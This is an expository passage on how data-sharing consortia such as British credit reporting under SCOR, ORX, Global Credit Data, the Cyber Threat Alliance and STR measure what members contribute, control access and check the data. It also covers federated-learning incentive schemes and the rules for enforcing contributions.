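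Even a full subscriber may not use every kind of data for every purpose. The table gives the main rules for standard records.

| Purpose | Raw positive records | Score based on positive data | Raw negative records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding new customers | No | No | Only to remove people from a list |
| Offering products to existing customers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Assessing an application | Yes | Yes | Yes |
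| Managing an existing customer's credit | Only to manage arrears | Yes | Yes |

A score condenses a borrower's many records into one number, and nobody can work out any single record from it. Anna's bank can infer from a high score that she would probably repay a new loan, but not that she owes £4,700 on a rival's card. If the bank could see her raw records, it could try to win that business by offering to take over exactly that balance.

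A large lender's records could supply most of the information in a score, so the developer needs the consent of any subscriber that accounts for 20 per cent or more of the sample behind it. SCOR similarly caps each member's share of the data at 25 per cent in benchmarks that compare lenders' portfolios. The cap makes it harder to work out one lender's performance from the combined figures.

#### Finding and keeping customers

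Two of the seven principles deal with poaching. One bars subscribers from using shared data to target the customers of another specific subscriber, and the other bars them from using it to identify or select new prospects. The ban on targeting dates from at least 2006, when SCOR illustrated it with a lifestyle questionnaire on which someone mentions having a card from Organisation A. Organisation B buys the answers and checks them against the shared data. If it finds nothing negative, it has identified a good customer of Organisation A. The rules forbid this even though Organisation B never looks at a positive record.

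A lender may still check a mailing list against the shared data and remove people who are likely to have trouble repaying. It is not allowed to remove people whose very high scores suggest they won't respond, which is known as "topping". Removing bad risks protects both the lender and the borrower, whereas topping only makes marketing cheaper.

Once someone applies for credit, the lender can look at the raw positive records, but it may not use them to design a balance-transfer offer aimed at an account the applicant has with another subscriber. It also may not use the extra card data to turn away customers who would probably repay but bring in little revenue.

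These limits are harder to apply to price-comparison websites. A visitor wants to know which lenders would probably accept them, and the answer depends on shared data. SCOR lets a lender, or a firm applying the lender's rules on its behalf, check the visitor's file, but the website receives only the likely offers or an overall indicator of risk. When some visitors are applicants whom another member rejected, a lender may not ask the website to identify that member. The lender also may not study how the share of quotes that lead to applications varies with the credit data, since this would help it set its product strategy.

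#### The effect on the choice to contribute

In the earlier model, a firm that values access at 10, pays 1 to supply data and loses 12 to disclosure loses 3 overall if it contributes. Suppose limits on use stop rivals from searching the pool for the firm's customers, which cuts its disclosure loss from 12 to 4. The firm can't search for its rivals' customers either, so suppose the value of access falls from 10 to 7. Contributing now brings a net gain of 7 − 1 − 4 = 2, so the firm joins.

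The limits help only if they reduce the disclosure loss by more than they reduce the value of access. If the value of access also fell by 8, the firm would still be at −3. Lenders have good reason to expect the disclosure loss to fall by more. Much of a credit file's value comes from avoiding bad loans, which the limits still allow. Competition for good borrowers also lowers interest rates, so a lender that loses a customer usually loses more than the winning lender gains.

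However, some of the lenders' savings come at the expense of borrowers who would otherwise have received better offers or more credit, as PayNet's good payers did. British consumers with good records can still get a better deal, but they generally have to apply or use a comparison site first. SCOR denies that its rules restrict competition, arguing that any organisation may share data and that the rules create a level playing field. Open membership answers the complaint that the rules keep lenders out, but the rules could still stop members from competing for each other's customers.

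Limits on how lenders use data are harder to enforce than access levels. An agency can withhold positive data from a subscriber that shares only default data, but it may not know how a lender chose the names on a mailing list. SCOR makes the lender responsible for complying with the limits and allows the agency to ask for evidence.

### Access in exchange for a promise

Some lenders need longer than three months to supply their data, often because their systems cannot produce it. SCOR lets them use certain data in the meantime if a senior executive signs a commitment to share. The lender has 12 months to supply the extra card data.

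A bank may use scores based on positive data to manage its current accounts if it already reports all defaults on them, reports positive data on its other lending, and commits to sharing positive data on current accounts within about five years. It must confirm its progress each year. Until it shares this data, it may use the scores when a customer asks for a larger overdraft, but not to offer one unprompted. SCOR restricts the bank's use of the data to compensate for the unequal exchange, as it does with debt purchasers.

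SCOR made such an exception for merchant acquirers, the firms that process card payments for shops. An acquirer takes a risk when it opens an account for a shop, so it wants to see credit data, but its accounts have no scheduled payments and don't fit the usual reporting codes. In 1999 SCOR gave acquirers access at the level shared by the card issuer, so they could rely on the issuer's contribution. Independent firms later entered the business, and in 2013, 14 years after granting that access, SCOR agreed that acquirers should report on their own accounts, using a simplified set of codes.

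Acquirers that banks owned or had once owned kept their access, but they would lose access to positive data if they did not supply their own by 2016. Independent acquirers got no data until they had supplied data on their defaults. These new entrants faced a stricter rule than established firms that had used the pool for over a decade. Starting without access gave the independents a stronger reason to supply data quickly, but put them at a disadvantage until they did.

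### Codes and contracts

SCOR can only recommend rules to the organisations it represents, so contracts are what make the Principles binding. ABCUL, for example, tells credit unions that they must comply as part of their agreement with a credit reference agency. If a subscriber refuses, the agency can end its access, and a dispute may go to SCOR on appeal. The FCA has also proposed putting the limits on use into regulation. According to JD Supra's *Credit information*, firms covered by the FCA's new reporting requirement could use the data they share only to promote responsible lending.

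New Zealand's lenders drew up their own code, the *Principles of Reciprocity*, after a change in privacy rules let them share repayment histories from April 2012. The parties accept the principles before they take part in sharing, but the agreement is expressly non-binding. A code like this can define a fair exchange, but it needs some other means of stopping a lender that takes more than it gives.

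Australia has its own code, the Principles of Reciprocity and Data Exchange. Like the British rules, it divides data into tiers and sets deadlines for lenders to supply data on their whole portfolio. It also bans members from supplying the data outside the scheme. This protects the give-to-get rule, since a lender that could get the same records elsewhere would have less reason to contribute. The British rules address the same risk by restricting the agencies, which may release shared data only as those rules permit and need SCOR's written agreement before giving a non-subscriber special access.

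American consumer lenders have no written reciprocity code, so any exchange depends on contracts and custom. Local bureaus once paid one another in scrip, and a bureau that requested more reports than it supplied presumably had to buy more scrip. Unlike British subscription levels, this system took account of volume.

PayNet also worked by contract, but it protected contributors by leaving lenders' names and interest rates out of the record, whereas Britain's SCOR relies heavily on rules about what a lender may do with a record. PayNet's approach needs less policing because members cannot misuse information they never receive, but it also deprives honest members of details they could have used to judge a borrower.

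Britain also has pools of trade credit data with no give-to-get rule. Trade credit is the time a supplier gives a business customer to pay an invoice. Agencies collect payment records from suppliers, combine all the accounts they know of for each customer, and provide summaries to any subscriber to their credit reports, including banks that supply nothing. Suppliers contributed even though they got no access to the banks' records in return, so a pool can start without a give-to-get rule. But suppliers may have less to lose than lenders by sharing data, since a summary across many accounts reveals little about any one supplier's dealings.

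In 2015 SCOR offered suppliers a more equal exchange. A supplier that reports all its unpaid invoices and updates them monthly can now see scores and summaries based on lenders' records of business borrowers, but not the individual accounts. If a supplier has provided no data after three months, the agency withdraws its access.

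## How benchmarking consortia measure what a member gives

A British lender gets back the kind of record it puts in, however many accounts it reports. This works because lenders keep similar records. Bank frauds, signs of a cyberattack and hotel bookings are harder to sort into levels, so the operators of other pools have had to choose their own measures of a fair contribution. Some look at which categories a member reports, while others look at whether it reports everything, how many points its data earn, or whether it meets a minimum for entry.

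### Access by category

ORX's founders, who began their discussions in 2001, chose to measure each bank's contribution by category of loss. Under the plan in *New multi-bank op risk data pooling venture*, a bank that reported its retail losses but not its trading losses would not see other banks' trading losses.

As in British credit reporting, a member can keep a sensitive line of business out of the pool. But banks have the most to hide where their losses are worst, so those categories may attract the fewest contributors. Access also doesn't depend on how much a bank submits within a category, so a bank would get the same access for ten losses as for a thousand. And a bank about to start trading derivatives has no derivatives losses to submit, although it could learn a great deal from other banks' mistakes.

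The category limit probably no longer applies. By 2012 ORX was already asking its members for losses from every category, and it now checks the data after each quarterly submission and then makes them available to all users of the service. Members' contracts could still contain a limit.

ORX's small membership may be one reason. It had 15 members when its chairman said, in *ORX seeks to double membership*, that it needed between 20 and 30. If 15 banks each choose which categories to report, some categories will have only three or four contributors, too few for useful statistics and perhaps too few to hide which bank had which loss.

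### Reporting everything

*Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (Laycock, 2011) required ORX members to report losses from all their banking activities in every country. British credit reporting has a similar completeness rule, and Agri Stats allegedly applied one to meat processors' plants.

Without a lower limit, a completeness rule would require members to report every loss, however small. The 2011 edition, as revised in July 2012, set the limit at €20,000 per event. Losses with the same underlying cause count as one event. If a bank's pricing error forces it to refund €10 to each of 5,000 customers, the bank reports one loss of €50,000. It would not report five unrelated frauds of €15,000 each, although they total €75,000.

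A reporting template from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) uses the same €20,000 threshold as ORX for the loss totals that banks disclose. A bank that fills it in already has most of the records ORX wants, so supplying them probably takes little extra work.

Members submit data every quarter, in a two-week window that opens at least six weeks after the quarter ends. Each submission contains the bank's full loss history, back to January 2002 for the founders. The bank may also correct earlier records, which matters for lawsuits because their final cost may not be clear for years.

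Laycock allowed a new member that lacked good data on some of its activities to report only the rest, as long as it had a plan for filling the gap. The member also had to leave those activities out of the income figures it submitted. ORX members use income to compare loss rates, so a bank that omitted its American losses but included its American income would look safer than it was.

#### What members risk by reporting everything

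Full reporting exposes a bank more than reporting by category, so ORX makes the data it returns harder to trace to a particular bank. Members report the country of each loss, but the data they receive shows only the region. When a new member brings in old losses, ORX waits for a special cycle in which at least four banks submit historical data, so that nobody can attribute a batch of old losses to the newcomer.

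When a bank leaves ORX, ORX keeps the bank's loss records and continues to show them to current members. If the records disappeared, members could compare the old and new files and identify the bank's losses. British credit agencies, by contrast, remove a departing lender's live accounts. Joining ORX is therefore a bigger commitment than sharing data with those agencies, because a bank can stop reporting losses but cannot withdraw the ones it has already reported.

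Under a completeness rule, a well-run bank with 50 losses and a careless one with 5,000 get the same access if both report everything. This is sensible, because a rule based on volume would favour the careless bank. But completeness is hard to verify, because ORX sees only the losses a bank submits, not all the losses it had.

#### ORX today

Non-members can download the current edition of ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2025) for free, and some use it to organise their own loss records. To join, a firm must be able to submit data that meets the standards. ORX also charges a joining fee of £59,500 and a subscription of £47,250 for 2026.

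ORX now uses data from 79 banks for its annual summary. Its database holds 1,292,110 events, about 20 times as many as it held after its first five years. Gross losses from these events total €674 billion, an average of roughly €520,000 each.

ORX also sells some information to firms that don't share losses. Its ORX Lite service includes the full annual loss report but not the loss data exchange. A firm can therefore buy the general trends, but it must contribute to get the global records of individual events.

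### Global Credit Data's two kinds of default

Global Credit Data, a non-profit association of banks, pools records of defaulted loans. Banks use these records to estimate how much of a defaulted loan they are likely to recover. ICC (2022), a study of bank guarantees by the International Chamber of Commerce, describes the pool as "give to get", meaning that members that supply high-quality data receive detailed data from other contributors.

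Global Credit Data's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds a condition much like a British subscription level. Banks that submit only resolved defaults receive only resolved defaults, while those that also submit unresolved ones receive both. A default counts as resolved once the bank is satisfied that it knows the final financial outcome, and a borrower counts as resolved only when all its loans are.

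Leaving out unresolved defaults overstates recovery rates because difficult recoveries tend to take longest. Suppose a bank has ten defaults of equal size from the same year. It quickly recovers 90 per cent of the money on six and is still in court over the other four, where it will eventually recover 30 per cent. The recovery rate is 90 per cent for the resolved cases alone but 66 per cent across all ten. A bank that withholds its open cases gets data from other members that overstates recoveries in the same way.

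By 2026 Global Credit Data had data on more than 330,000 defaulted loans and credit lines from over 60 lenders. About 225,000 involved small and medium-sized businesses, and only 7,000 involved banks and finance companies. A rule that counted records would treat a default by a bank and a default by a small business as equal, even though the bank default would increase the data for its group by a percentage about 32 times as large.

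Other pools require much less data. Crisil, an analytics company, runs one for loans that seldom default. According to Crisil's *Low Default Portfolios (LDP)*, a bank supplies borrowers' names, locations and industries once a year, with the date of any default, but not the amounts lent or the borrowers' accounts. Only banks that contribute can subscribe. The short list makes joining easier and means a bank discloses less, but members cannot use the data to estimate how much they would lose in a default.

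### Points for each item

Counting makes more sense when members produce thousands of small items a day. Competing security companies set up the Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit, to exchange "observables", which are signs of attacks such as malicious files and internet addresses. When one member finds a new observable, the others can block it for their own customers within minutes.

The Alliance's president, Michael Daniel, explained the scoring in Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it’s good to share* (2017). An observable new to the Alliance earned 5 points. Each piece of context, such as the group behind an attack or the industry it targeted, earned 10. Every member had to earn at least 10,000 points a day, which it could do with 2,000 new observables and no context, or with 400 new observables and two pieces of context for each.

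Rewarding members only for new observables discourages them from submitting what everyone already has. Such duplicates are a common problem in these pools. AMTSO (2025), an industry body for security testing that runs an exchange of malicious files, announced that nearly a third of the samples submitted to its platform appeared there first. Most of the rest must already have appeared elsewhere.

The minimum also addresses a complaint about earlier exchanges. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The Cyber Threat Alliance*, large companies often supply most of the data because they have the resources to gather it, while smaller members take more than they give, which causes resentment. The Alliance expels companies that don't contribute.

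#### How the scoring changed

Daniel said in 2017 that the Alliance would refine the scores as it learned what its members found most useful. Neil Jenkins, its chief analytic officer, later described a score that rewards prompt sharing as well as context. Jenkins gives no point values in *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here's how we're doing it*, so it is unclear how much a member gains by reporting an attack an hour earlier.

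The deadline has also changed for at least some members. SOCRadar, a security company that joined as an affiliate, must share a minimum amount each week. A weekly target is easier for a small firm, which may find plenty one day and nothing the next.

#### When points and usefulness disagree

The 2017 scores can rank members in the wrong order. Suppose member X submits 3,000 new addresses in a day with no context. Member Y investigates fewer attacks in more depth, and submits 150 addresses with four pieces of context each. Only 1 per cent of X's addresses later appear in attacks on other members' customers, compared with 60 per cent of Y's.

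| | Member X | Member Y |
|---|---|---|
| New addresses | 3,000 | 150 |
| Pieces of context for each | 0 | 4 |
| Points | 15,000 | 6,750 |
| Addresses that help another member stop an attack | 30 | 90 |

Y's data stop three times as many attacks, but Y misses the daily minimum and X easily passes it. The Alliance could put Y ahead by raising the reward for context from 10 points to 24, but members would then have good reason to attach as many labels as possible, whether or not the labels helped anyone. The Alliance could instead award points when an address turns up in an attack, but those points would come late and depend on other members reporting the match.

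Some of the Alliance's most useful sharing may have little to do with points. Members show one another research and blog posts before publication, usually 24 to 72 hours ahead, so that the others can prepare defences. Jenkins counted more than 215 such reports after May 2018 and linked the growth of the practice to trust between members. Dark Reading's *Cyber Threat Alliance Extends Membership to 6+ Leading Cybersecurity Companies* later put the total above 675, when members were sharing 350,000 to 400,000 observables a day. One report that explains a new kind of attack could be more useful than a day's observables, even though a few hundred reports would add very little to a count of items.

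### A minimum for entry

Hotels have a much simpler exchange. STR, a subsidiary of the property-data company CoStar, lets a hotel choose a group of rivals, called a competitive set, and compare its results with their combined results. The basic data each hotel contributes are the number of rooms it had available, the number it sold and the revenue from those sales.

CoStar's *Hotel Benchmarking Product Terms and Conditions*, in force since September 2025, require hotels to submit timely, accurate and complete data in order to receive reports. A hotel counts as participating if it has submitted data for the current month or for three of the last four months. The type of data a hotel provides determines the kind of licence it gets. Reports delivered through STR's application generally come daily, weekly or monthly, depending on how often the hotel sends data.

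A minimum works well here because contributions are alike. A hotel with 80 rooms and one with 400 report the same few figures, and a comparison needs figures from both. By contrast, a security company could meet a similar minimum with 10,000 worthless addresses. However, a hotel that supplies rough figures gets the same comparison as one that supplies careful figures, unless CoStar notices the errors.

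#### How small a group can be

An average from a small group can reveal individual hotels' data, and with only one rival in the set, it would simply be that rival's figures. CoStar's *Competitive Set Guidelines* therefore require at least four participating hotels besides the one receiving the report. Three of these must have no parent company, operator or owner in common with the recipient, and the set must include at least two unrelated companies.

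The guidelines also limit any one participant's share of the rooms in the set, not counting rooms that belong to the hotel receiving the report or its affiliates.

| Share of rooms in the set | Maximum |
|---|---|
| One hotel | 50% |
| One brand | 50% |
| One company | 70% |

Suppose a hotel compares itself with a set of four rivals, three with 100 rooms each and one with 400. The large rival has 57 per cent of the set's rooms, so its results would dominate the average. CoStar marks the set as non-compliant but keeps showing its results for up to 90 days while the hotel finds a better mix of rivals. If the large rival had 500 rooms, its share would be 62.5 per cent, and CoStar would hide the results immediately.

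These limits would not be enough if a hotel could change its set one rival at a time. For example, if one report showed that five rivals sold 350 rooms last night, and a second report without one of them showed 290, the hotel would know that the missing rival sold 60. To prevent this, CoStar generally requires a change to involve at least two hotels unrelated to the customer, so that subtraction gives only a combined figure. It also checks new reports against those that the hotel and its affiliates ordered over the past 12 months.

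A hotel can now also fill out a set with a "composite property", an anonymous blend of several hotels that CoStar chooses for their similar location, size and class. The hotel does not learn which rival supplied which figures.

Under the privacy rules, a hotel can contribute all the required data and still get no useful comparison. In a town with four hotels, each has only three local rivals, one fewer than the minimum. More than 20 per cent of the world's hotel rooms closed temporarily in 2020, and many sets "broke" as their members stopped reporting, according to Revenue Hub, a hotel-industry site. Mergers can also make a set unusable by putting more of its rooms under one company. Revenue Hub linked the share limits that STR introduced in January 2017 to mergers such as Marriott's with Starwood.

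### Better results for more data

A member of the Alliance gets the same database whether it earns 10,000 points or 100,000, so it has little reason to contribute more than the minimum. Computer scientists have designed schemes that avoid this by giving members a better result for each extra contribution. Most of this work concerns federated learning, in which several organisations train one AI model together without having to pool their raw data.

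*Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) models a group whose members each decide how much data to generate. If every member gets the finished model regardless of what it contributes, free-riding becomes so severe that the benefits of sharing disappear. The paper proposes "accuracy shaping", in which the operator gives less accurate models to members that contribute less, and proves that this prevents free-riding without payments.

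#### An example with five firms

Suppose a model trained on *m* units of data is worth 100 − 400/*m* to a firm, and each unit costs 1 to collect. A firm working alone collects 20 units, because beyond that point another unit adds less than it costs. Its model is worth 80, which leaves 60 after the cost of the data.

Suppose five such firms pool their data, and all get the resulting model. Once the pool holds 20 units, no firm gains by adding more. If they share the work equally, each supplies 4 units. They save money, but the model is no better than one any of them could have built alone.

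*Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution* (2023) describes shaping, which ties the quality of the model a firm receives to how much data it contributes. A firm that contributes no more than it would have collected for itself, 20 units in this example, gets only the model it could have trained on its own data. If it contributes more, its model improves by more than the extra data alone would achieve. Once its contribution reaches a higher target, it gets the full pooled model.

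The operator can raise the target until a firm is barely willing to meet it. With five firms, that happens at about 38 units each. The pool then holds about 190 units and the full model is worth 98, but each firm has spent 38, so it again ends up with 60.

| Arrangement | Units from each firm | Value of the model | Left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm works alone | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Everyone gets the pooled model | 4 | 80 | 76 |
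| Shaping, to collect the most data | 38 | 98 | 60 |
| Best result for the firms | 9 | 91 | 82 |

Karimireddy and colleagues aim to maximise the data each member generates rather than what members gain. In this example, the firms are better off with free-riding than with the strictest shaping. A member-owned consortium would probably choose a lower target, closer to 9 units each. A strict target makes more sense if people outside the pool also benefit from a better model.

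#### Where the assumptions fail

Data in real pools is seldom interchangeable, which the example assumes when it describes a firm's contribution with one number. Global Credit Data gains more from a rare default by a bank than from another small-business default, and member Y's 150 addresses were worth more than X's 3,000. An operator could weight the data by usefulness, but it would first have to measure usefulness, which the Alliance has been trying to do with its points.

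Firms in these models can also collect more data if the reward is high enough, but a bank can only decide how many of its operational losses to report.

Setting the target is also hard because the operator needs to know how much data each firm would have collected alone, which depends on the firm's costs and on how much it values accuracy. Firms have an incentive to understate how much they could contribute.

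The example also leaves out the business that a firm loses when rivals learn from its data. If a firm loses customers as well as money with each unit it supplies, a target of 38 may drive it out of the pool. Firms also care who receives their data, and getting a better model in return does not address that concern. Reittinger, Grill and Pernul (2025), in *Share and benefit*, interviewed 15 security professionals and found that organisations prefer to share threat data with recipients they know, partly to build trust and partly to comply with European privacy law.

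An operator can penalize a member by returning a slightly less accurate model, but a list of malicious addresses is harder to degrade slightly. The operator would have to leave some addresses out or send them late. Part of the penalty would then fall on the member's customers, who could suffer attacks that the other members already knew how to stop.

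## How contributions are checked

A member can meet any of these measures with false data. A lender might report a customer's £500 debt as £5,000, which makes her look like a bad risk to its rivals, or leave her account out. She may notice the false balance and dispute it, but a missing account is harder to find because the pool contains no record to check.

Operators check contributions in several ways. The table lists these checks from most to least reliant on the member's word.

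| Check | Evidence used | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | The member's own statement | Mistakes that staff find while preparing the statement | Anything the member hides or has overlooked |
| Format and range tests | The submitted file | Empty fields, impossible dates or amounts | Plausible false entries, omissions |
| Comparison with past submissions | The member's earlier files | Old figures sent again, accounts that vanish | Accounts the member never reported |
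| Comparison with outside records | Borrowers, public registers, other members | False entries that someone can contradict | Events that left no outside record |
| On-site audit | The member's own files | False and missing entries in the sample | Events the member never wrote down |
| Direct extraction | The member's computer systems | Changes made between the system and the report | Events kept out of the system |

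### Taking the member's word

British lenders certify their own compliance with the Principles. The seventh makes each subscriber responsible for monitoring itself and for the quality, completeness and accuracy of the data it supplies. Self-certification dates from 2006, when a parliamentary committee had taken a close interest in credit data and the industry was unsure how to show that lenders followed the rules. SCOR told subscribers that, as a baseline, they would receive a questionnaire asking them to assess their own compliance.

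Under the rules in SCOR (2008), a lender had 28 days after adopting the Principles to name a senior compliance officer. SCOR could then ask the lender's chief executive, through the credit reference agency, to confirm compliance. By 2018 SCOR had changed the wording from "may" to "will" and extended the requirement to the agencies' own chief executives, but it still asked for confirmation only "from time to time".

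In practice, lenders were certified every three years, according to *Credit Information Market Interim Report 3* by the Interim Working Group, which the FCA formed to design SCOR's successor. A lender that reports monthly sends 36 files between certificates. The group thought this too infrequent, and it found no sign that anyone had used the clause on certifying the agencies.

A lender that receives data in exchange for a promise to contribute its own later must send its agency a commitment letter naming an accountable compliance officer and the executive who signs it. The agency cannot check the promise until the data exist, but the letter establishes who must answer for it. Before card issuers can see other issuers' extra card data, they must declare whether they share their own. New subscribers must also tell the agency immediately if they buy or sell a portfolio or launch a product.

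Australia requires certification more often. The Australian Retail Credit Association (ARCA) wrote the country's reciprocity code, which a subsidiary administers. Three credit bureaus and 46 lenders had signed the code by the time of *Principles of Reciprocity and Data Exchange (PRDE)* (2020), ARCA's application to the competition authority to renew its approval of the code. Each signatory must certify every year that it complies, within ten business days of a request. The person who signs must be sufficiently senior and have access to the relevant records, and the administrator can demand supporting evidence.

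The Interim Working Group noted that ARCA was hiring more compliance staff after concluding that annual attestation did not provide good enough oversight. The group still proposed annual attestation for Britain, but combined it with regular self-assessments and a right to audit. It also suggested turning the self-assessment answers into an industry benchmark so that lenders could compare their compliance, though this benchmark would also rely on self-reported data.

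The Interim Working Group's *Response to the FCA Credit Information Market Study* (2024) set out six levels of policing, from signing up to the rules to full enforcement. The group chose a level near the middle, where the governing body mostly reacts to problems but occasionally looks for them. It rejected supervision on the FCA's own model, with frequent reports and regular meetings, because this would be too expensive and would duplicate the FCA's work. Ideally the level would have reflected the harm that breaches cause, but the FCA had not estimated that harm and the group had no time to do so.

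### Testing the file

A computer can easily test every record and reject errors such as a default dated before the account opened or a balance containing a letter. SCOR requires members to follow the agencies' reporting specifications, and the agencies contact lenders whose files are late or defective. Under the working group's proposals, standard contracts would also let an agency stop loading a lender's file if it had concerns about the file's quality. That would keep bad records out of the pool, but the good records in the same file would go out of date.

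Operators can test contributions differently. ARCA found that supplying several Australian bureaus cost lenders slightly more than it had expected, and blamed both differences in how the bureaus validated data and old problems in lenders' own records. ARCA was defending its code against the charge that the code imposed costs, so it had reason to look for other causes.

An operator learns more by comparing a file with the previous one. Suppose a lender reported 10,000 open accounts last month, and this month it reports 200 new accounts and 150 closures. The new file should contain 10,050 open accounts. If it contains only 9,970, then 80 are unaccounted for. The operator can also compare individual accounts, since a borrower who was two months behind in May cannot be six months behind in June.

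ORX can compare a bank's quarterly loss histories in the same way, but a difference is only a reason to ask the bank about it, because banks may correct the figures for old losses.

These comparisons catch a lender that starts hiding accounts, but not one that has always hidden them. If the lender in the example had left out the same 500 accounts from the beginning, its monthly totals would still agree.

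### Evidence from outside the member

Borrowers check credit data at no cost to the operator, but they need to know whom to challenge. Under SCOR's terms for trade credit, an agency must be able to tell a customer which supplier provided a disputed record, and the supplier must respond whether the complaint comes directly from the customer or through the agency. An operator that can trace each entry to its source can meet this requirement and still hide contributors' names from other members.

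Disputes remove some kinds of error more than others. Suppose a pool contains 100 false defaults and lacks 100 real ones. If borrowers get 60 of the false defaults corrected and report none of the missing ones, the pool still has 40 false defaults and 100 omissions. It is more accurate than before, but it now makes borrowers look safer than they are. A borrower may also complain if a lender leaves out a loan she has repaid on time, since that record would help her get credit. Borrowers are therefore a better check on lenders that hide good accounts than on lenders that hide bad ones.

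The FCA has proposed rules that would make firms responsible for accuracy and corrections, according to JD Supra. This would strengthen a borrower's complaint, but someone would still have to notice the error.

Credit agencies also have evidence that few other operators have, the search footprint usually left when a lender checks an applicant's file. An agency could compare a lender's application searches with the new accounts it later reports. If a lender ran 10,000 searches in each of two years but reported 4,000 new accounts in the first and 1,500 in the second, it may have become stricter or stopped reporting some accounts. The agency would not know which, but it would have a reason to investigate.

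An outside record can reveal what a member left out, because it exists whether or not the member reports anything. PayNet, for example, consulted public filings on collateral. A manufacturing fault that a company finds and fixes internally may leave no such record.

### Looking inside the member

SCOR expects agencies' contracts to include a right to audit how clients handle data, covering both what lenders supply and how they use shared data. A bank that filters the data in its own systems must refresh that data at least quarterly. If it builds its own scores from raw records, it must be able to prove that staff see those records only to manage arrears. Firms that match visitors to loan offers on comparison websites must give the agency a full list of the lenders they serve, so the agency can confirm that each belongs to the pool. These firms may keep the credit data for up to 90 days to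 leave an audit trail.

The Interim Working Group proposed that SCOR's successor audit a subscriber only with "due cause". This saves money and spares honest members, but it makes omissions hard to find because a lender that leaves out an account may create no evidence to justify an audit. Random audits would solve this problem because they don't require prior suspicion.

An auditor who starts with records in the pool and looks for the documents behind them will find false entries but not omissions. To find omissions, the auditor must start with the member's own files and check whether each one reached the pool.

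American life insurers share medical information about applicants through an exchange called MIB. An insurer that discovers a significant condition while assessing an applicant reports it as a short code. If the applicant later goes to another member, that insurer sees the code and must investigate for itself, since MIB's rules forbid members to refuse cover because of the code alone. The investigation may expose a false code. But if the first insurer reported nothing, the second has no code to investigate and may accept the applicant without learning of the condition.

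An auditor could find the omission by drawing a random sample of the first insurer's completed applications, reading the medical evidence, and checking which codes the insurer sent. If one file in 50 lacks a required code, a sample of 100 has about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one such file, and a sample of 50 has about a 64 per cent chance. The auditor also needs medical knowledge, because deciding whether a test result required a code may take judgement.

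An operator that extracts data directly from a member's systems, as PayNet and Agri Stats did, doesn't have to rely on a sample. The member has little opportunity to edit its records first, and lenders and meat processors have good reason to keep accurate accounts for their own use. Extraction works less well for information that staff can choose not to record. If an engineer mentions a failed test in a meeting and nobody writes it down, neither extraction nor an audit of the files will find it.

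### Comparing members with one another

When several members measure the same thing, an operator can compare each member's submission with the others' without seeing anyone's files. *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) describes a pool that does this automatically. Each firm pays to collect data from the same normal distribution and wants to estimate the distribution's average. To stop a firm from collecting very little data and inventing the rest, the operator adds random noise to the data the firm gets back, and adds more the further the firm's submission is from everyone else's.

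#### An example with repair costs

Suppose five firms want to know the average cost of repairing a common machine. Individual repair costs have a standard deviation of £10, and each firm has four bills. Firm A's bills average £102.

The operator sets aside four of the other firms' 16 bills at random. These four average £99, which differs from A's average by £3, so the operator adds random noise with a standard deviation of £3 to each of the other 12 bills. It can also set the standard deviation to a larger or smaller multiple of the gap. Firm A receives the four unaltered bills, the 12 noisy ones and a note of how much noise was added, so it can give the noisy bills less weight.

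If A adds £20 to each bill before submitting it, its reported average is £122 and the gap is £23, so the 12 bills come back with much more noise. A can still use its own true costs in its estimate, but it loses much of the benefit of the pool.

| What A does | Gap | Noise added to 12 bills | Typical error in A's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone with four bills | – | – | £5.00 |
| Submits its true bills | £3 | £3 | £2.29 |
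| Adds £20 to each bill | £23 | £23 | £3.18 |
| Gets all 16 bills without noise | – | – | £2.24 |

The noise reduces the honest firm's accuracy very little. The dishonest firm is punished with a worse result rather than exclusion, and it still does better than it would alone.

#### Why honesty is the best reply

Firm A doesn't know the other firms' average when it submits its data. If they are honest, both averages vary around the same true cost. The average of four bills has a variance of 100/4 = 25, so the squared gap between two such averages is 25 + 25 = 50 on average. If A shifts its bills by an amount *s*, the expected squared gap becomes

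50 + *s*²

This is smallest when *s* is zero. Adding or subtracting £20 raises it to 450. A could reduce the gap by copying the other firms' average, but it sees their data only after submitting its own.

The comparison also discourages a firm from collecting too little data. If A collects only one repair bill and submits it four times, the copies do not make its average more reliable. The average has a variance of 100 instead of 25, and the expected squared gap rises to 125.

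Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium in their model and that each firm does at least as well as it would alone. The total cost of collecting data and making errors is at most twice the lowest possible. The result depends on the other firms being honest. If B, C, D and E all inflate their bills by £20, A's honest submission is the unusual one, so A gets the noisy data.

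#### When honest members differ

The mechanism also requires firms to sample from the same population. If A repairs larger machines than the others and its true average cost is £130, its honest reports would differ from theirs by about £30 every time, and it could get better data by falsely reporting £100. A bank that lends to students could face the same problem if the operator compared its default rate with those of banks that lend to wealthy pensioners.

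An operator can try to compare similar members or adjust for known differences such as machine size. But members know more about their own business than the operator does, and a firm with a suspicious figure can usually name some way it is unusual. Comparison is also weak when the group of similar firms is small. If the group has only two firms and their figures differ by £20, the operator can't tell which is wrong.

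The model also ignores competition, because it assumes that each firm cares only about its own accuracy and costs. In the example, lying raises A's typical error by about 89 pence. A will still lie if misleading its rivals about repair costs matters more to it than that loss of accuracy. The other firms then receive A's false bills, and the mechanism may add noise to their data because their honest figures differ from A's. The mechanism is therefore better suited to preventing laziness than sabotage.

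No credit bureau or benchmarking consortium is known to use this mechanism. PayNet's checks were simpler because they compared different lenders' reports on the same borrower, which should largely agree. An operator can also use a large gap to decide whom to question or audit. This is safer than adding noise automatically because an honest member can explain the gap.

### From a failed check to a penalty

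The table compares the process in Britain under SCOR with Australia's and with the one that the Interim Working Group proposed for SCOR's successor.

| | Britain under SCOR | Australia | Proposed British process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a case | An agency, a complainant, or SCOR after certification | The member itself, another signatory, or the administrator | The member itself, another subscriber, the governing body, or a confidential complainant |
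| First step | The agency works with the lender in private | The member has 30 days to agree a plan with the bureau and fix the problem | The agency agrees a plan with the lender in private |
| If that fails | A SCOR meeting, then mediation | All signatories see the plan and can object, then an industry panel reviews the case | The board decides, then notifies the regulator if the lender does not comply |
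| Final step | SCOR asks the agency to enforce its contract | An independent person makes a binding decision | An arbitrator makes a binding decision |

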